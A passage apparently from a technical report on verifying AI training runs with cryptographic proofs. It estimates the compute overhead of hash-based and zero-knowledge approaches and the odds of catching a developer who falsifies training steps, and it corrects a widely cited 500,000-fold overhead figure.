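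If the developer falsifies 5 percent of the steps, the verifier has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one with 50 checks and a chance of over 99.9 percent with 170. With 2 to 6 checks, the chance is only 10 to 26 percent. If the developer falsifies 1 percent of the steps, the hash-based budget of 50 to 170 checks gives a 39 to 82 percent chance of detection. Under either design, the verifier would almost certainly miss a single falsified step.

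Random checks also add computation to every step, because the developer must commit to its weights after each step, before it knows which steps the verifier will choose. Otherwise it could invent weights that fit the chosen step. An ordinary step in this run takes about 830 GPU-seconds on H100s. Committing to the weights at FlashProve's published rate would add 9 percent to that time, nearly the whole proving budget. At zkLLM's rate, it would add 38 percent to an A100 run. The developer must also commit to AdamW's two averages, which would triple both percentages.

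Encoding and hashing all three tables at Solberg's speeds would take about 1.4 seconds, or 0.2 percent of the step. A developer with an elliptic-curve prover could also publish ordinary hashes at every step and make the elliptic-curve commitments only for the steps the verifier chooses. The proof would then have to show that the hashes and the commitments refer to the same numbers.

Finally, the developer needs the weights and averages of whichever step the verifier picks. With 16-bit weights and 32-bit averages, storing them for all 100,000 steps would take 13 petabytes. It is cheaper to save occasional checkpoints and rerun the training from the last one before that step. The rerun must match the original exactly, which is easy with integers because the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

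### Where the figure of 500,000 comes from

Discussions of AI governance often treat proofs of training as impractical, citing a much higher overhead than these estimates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the compute overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at a factor of about 500,000. Its footnote takes the 803 seconds that zkLLM needed for a 13-billion-parameter model and assumes that this proof covers one token. In a separate benchmark, ordinary software generated 668 tokens per second on the same type of GPU. Multiplying 803 by 668 gives about 536,000.

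But zkLLM's proof covers 2,048 tokens, so the ratio should be about 260. The calculation is also for inference, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues later cited its result as a training overhead.

The corrected ratio is too low for training because generating 668 tokens per second uses only about 6 percent of the A100's peak arithmetic speed, partly because generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves. At 40 percent of the peak, the GPU would process about 4,800 tokens per second in a forward pass, and the ratio would be 1,900, the same as in the first table. The figure of 500,000 is more than 250 times too high for zkLLM on that GPU and at least 2,500 times too high for the hash-based estimates.

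*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a typical overhead factor of 1,000 or more for succinct proofs in general, which is closer to the elliptic-curve estimate and several times the hash-based one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that work over the previous two years had been narrowing the gap for inference. It lists evidence about how much computation training used as a future research direction.

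### The proposal for single-digit-percent overhead

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a $100 million budget. They reach this figure by proving only a small sample of the computation.

During training, the developer publishes hashes of six tables per layer at every step, and a separate device records hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step and some entries to check. The developer reruns that part on its GPUs and gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove it ran another program correctly. The virtual machine checks the results against the published hashes and recomputes the chosen entries with the same floating-point arithmetic as the GPUs.

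For a matrix product, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. This sampling replaces the sumcheck, which requires exact arithmetic.

Most of the 2 to 10 percent comes from making the training run exactly repeatable. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent for 8,192. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The proofs themselves would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the budget:

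| Type of check | Number in a 100,000-step run | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 |
| All layers, forward and backward | 10 | $14,000 |

Each $14,000 check takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs. That estimate is for only 2,048 tokens, while a real training step for such a model processes millions. An ordinary forward and backward pass on 2,048 tokens would take about 13 seconds on one H100, so even this sampled proof uses about 2 million times as much GPU time as the computation it checks.

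If the developer trained in integers, proving every entry of the same computation, including AdamW, would take about one GPU-hour instead of 7,200 at the hash-based rates above. The floating-point estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that a GPU proves a million constraints per second. Sable handles about a billion lookups per second, so a specialized floating-point prover might be much faster.

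If a developer falsified 1 percent of the steps, ten full-step checks would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a falsified step. The cheaper checks would catch widespread errors but could easily miss a change to a single operation. For general protection against a developer who adapts to the checks, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider 500 to 1,000 full-step checks, which would cost $7 million to $14 million and could by themselves take the total above 10 percent.

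Checking a limit on total training compute would cost far less, about $15,000 to $25,000. Extra steps would show up as extra network traffic, and wider layers would not match the hashes of the initial weights. A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared data would have to use undeclared data in about half the batches, so seven random checks would detect it with 99 percent probability.

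Much of the design is still untested. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, and the network recorder can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They consider the backward pass the greatest risk, because no one has proved one in native floating-point arithmetic for a transformer with even a million parameters.
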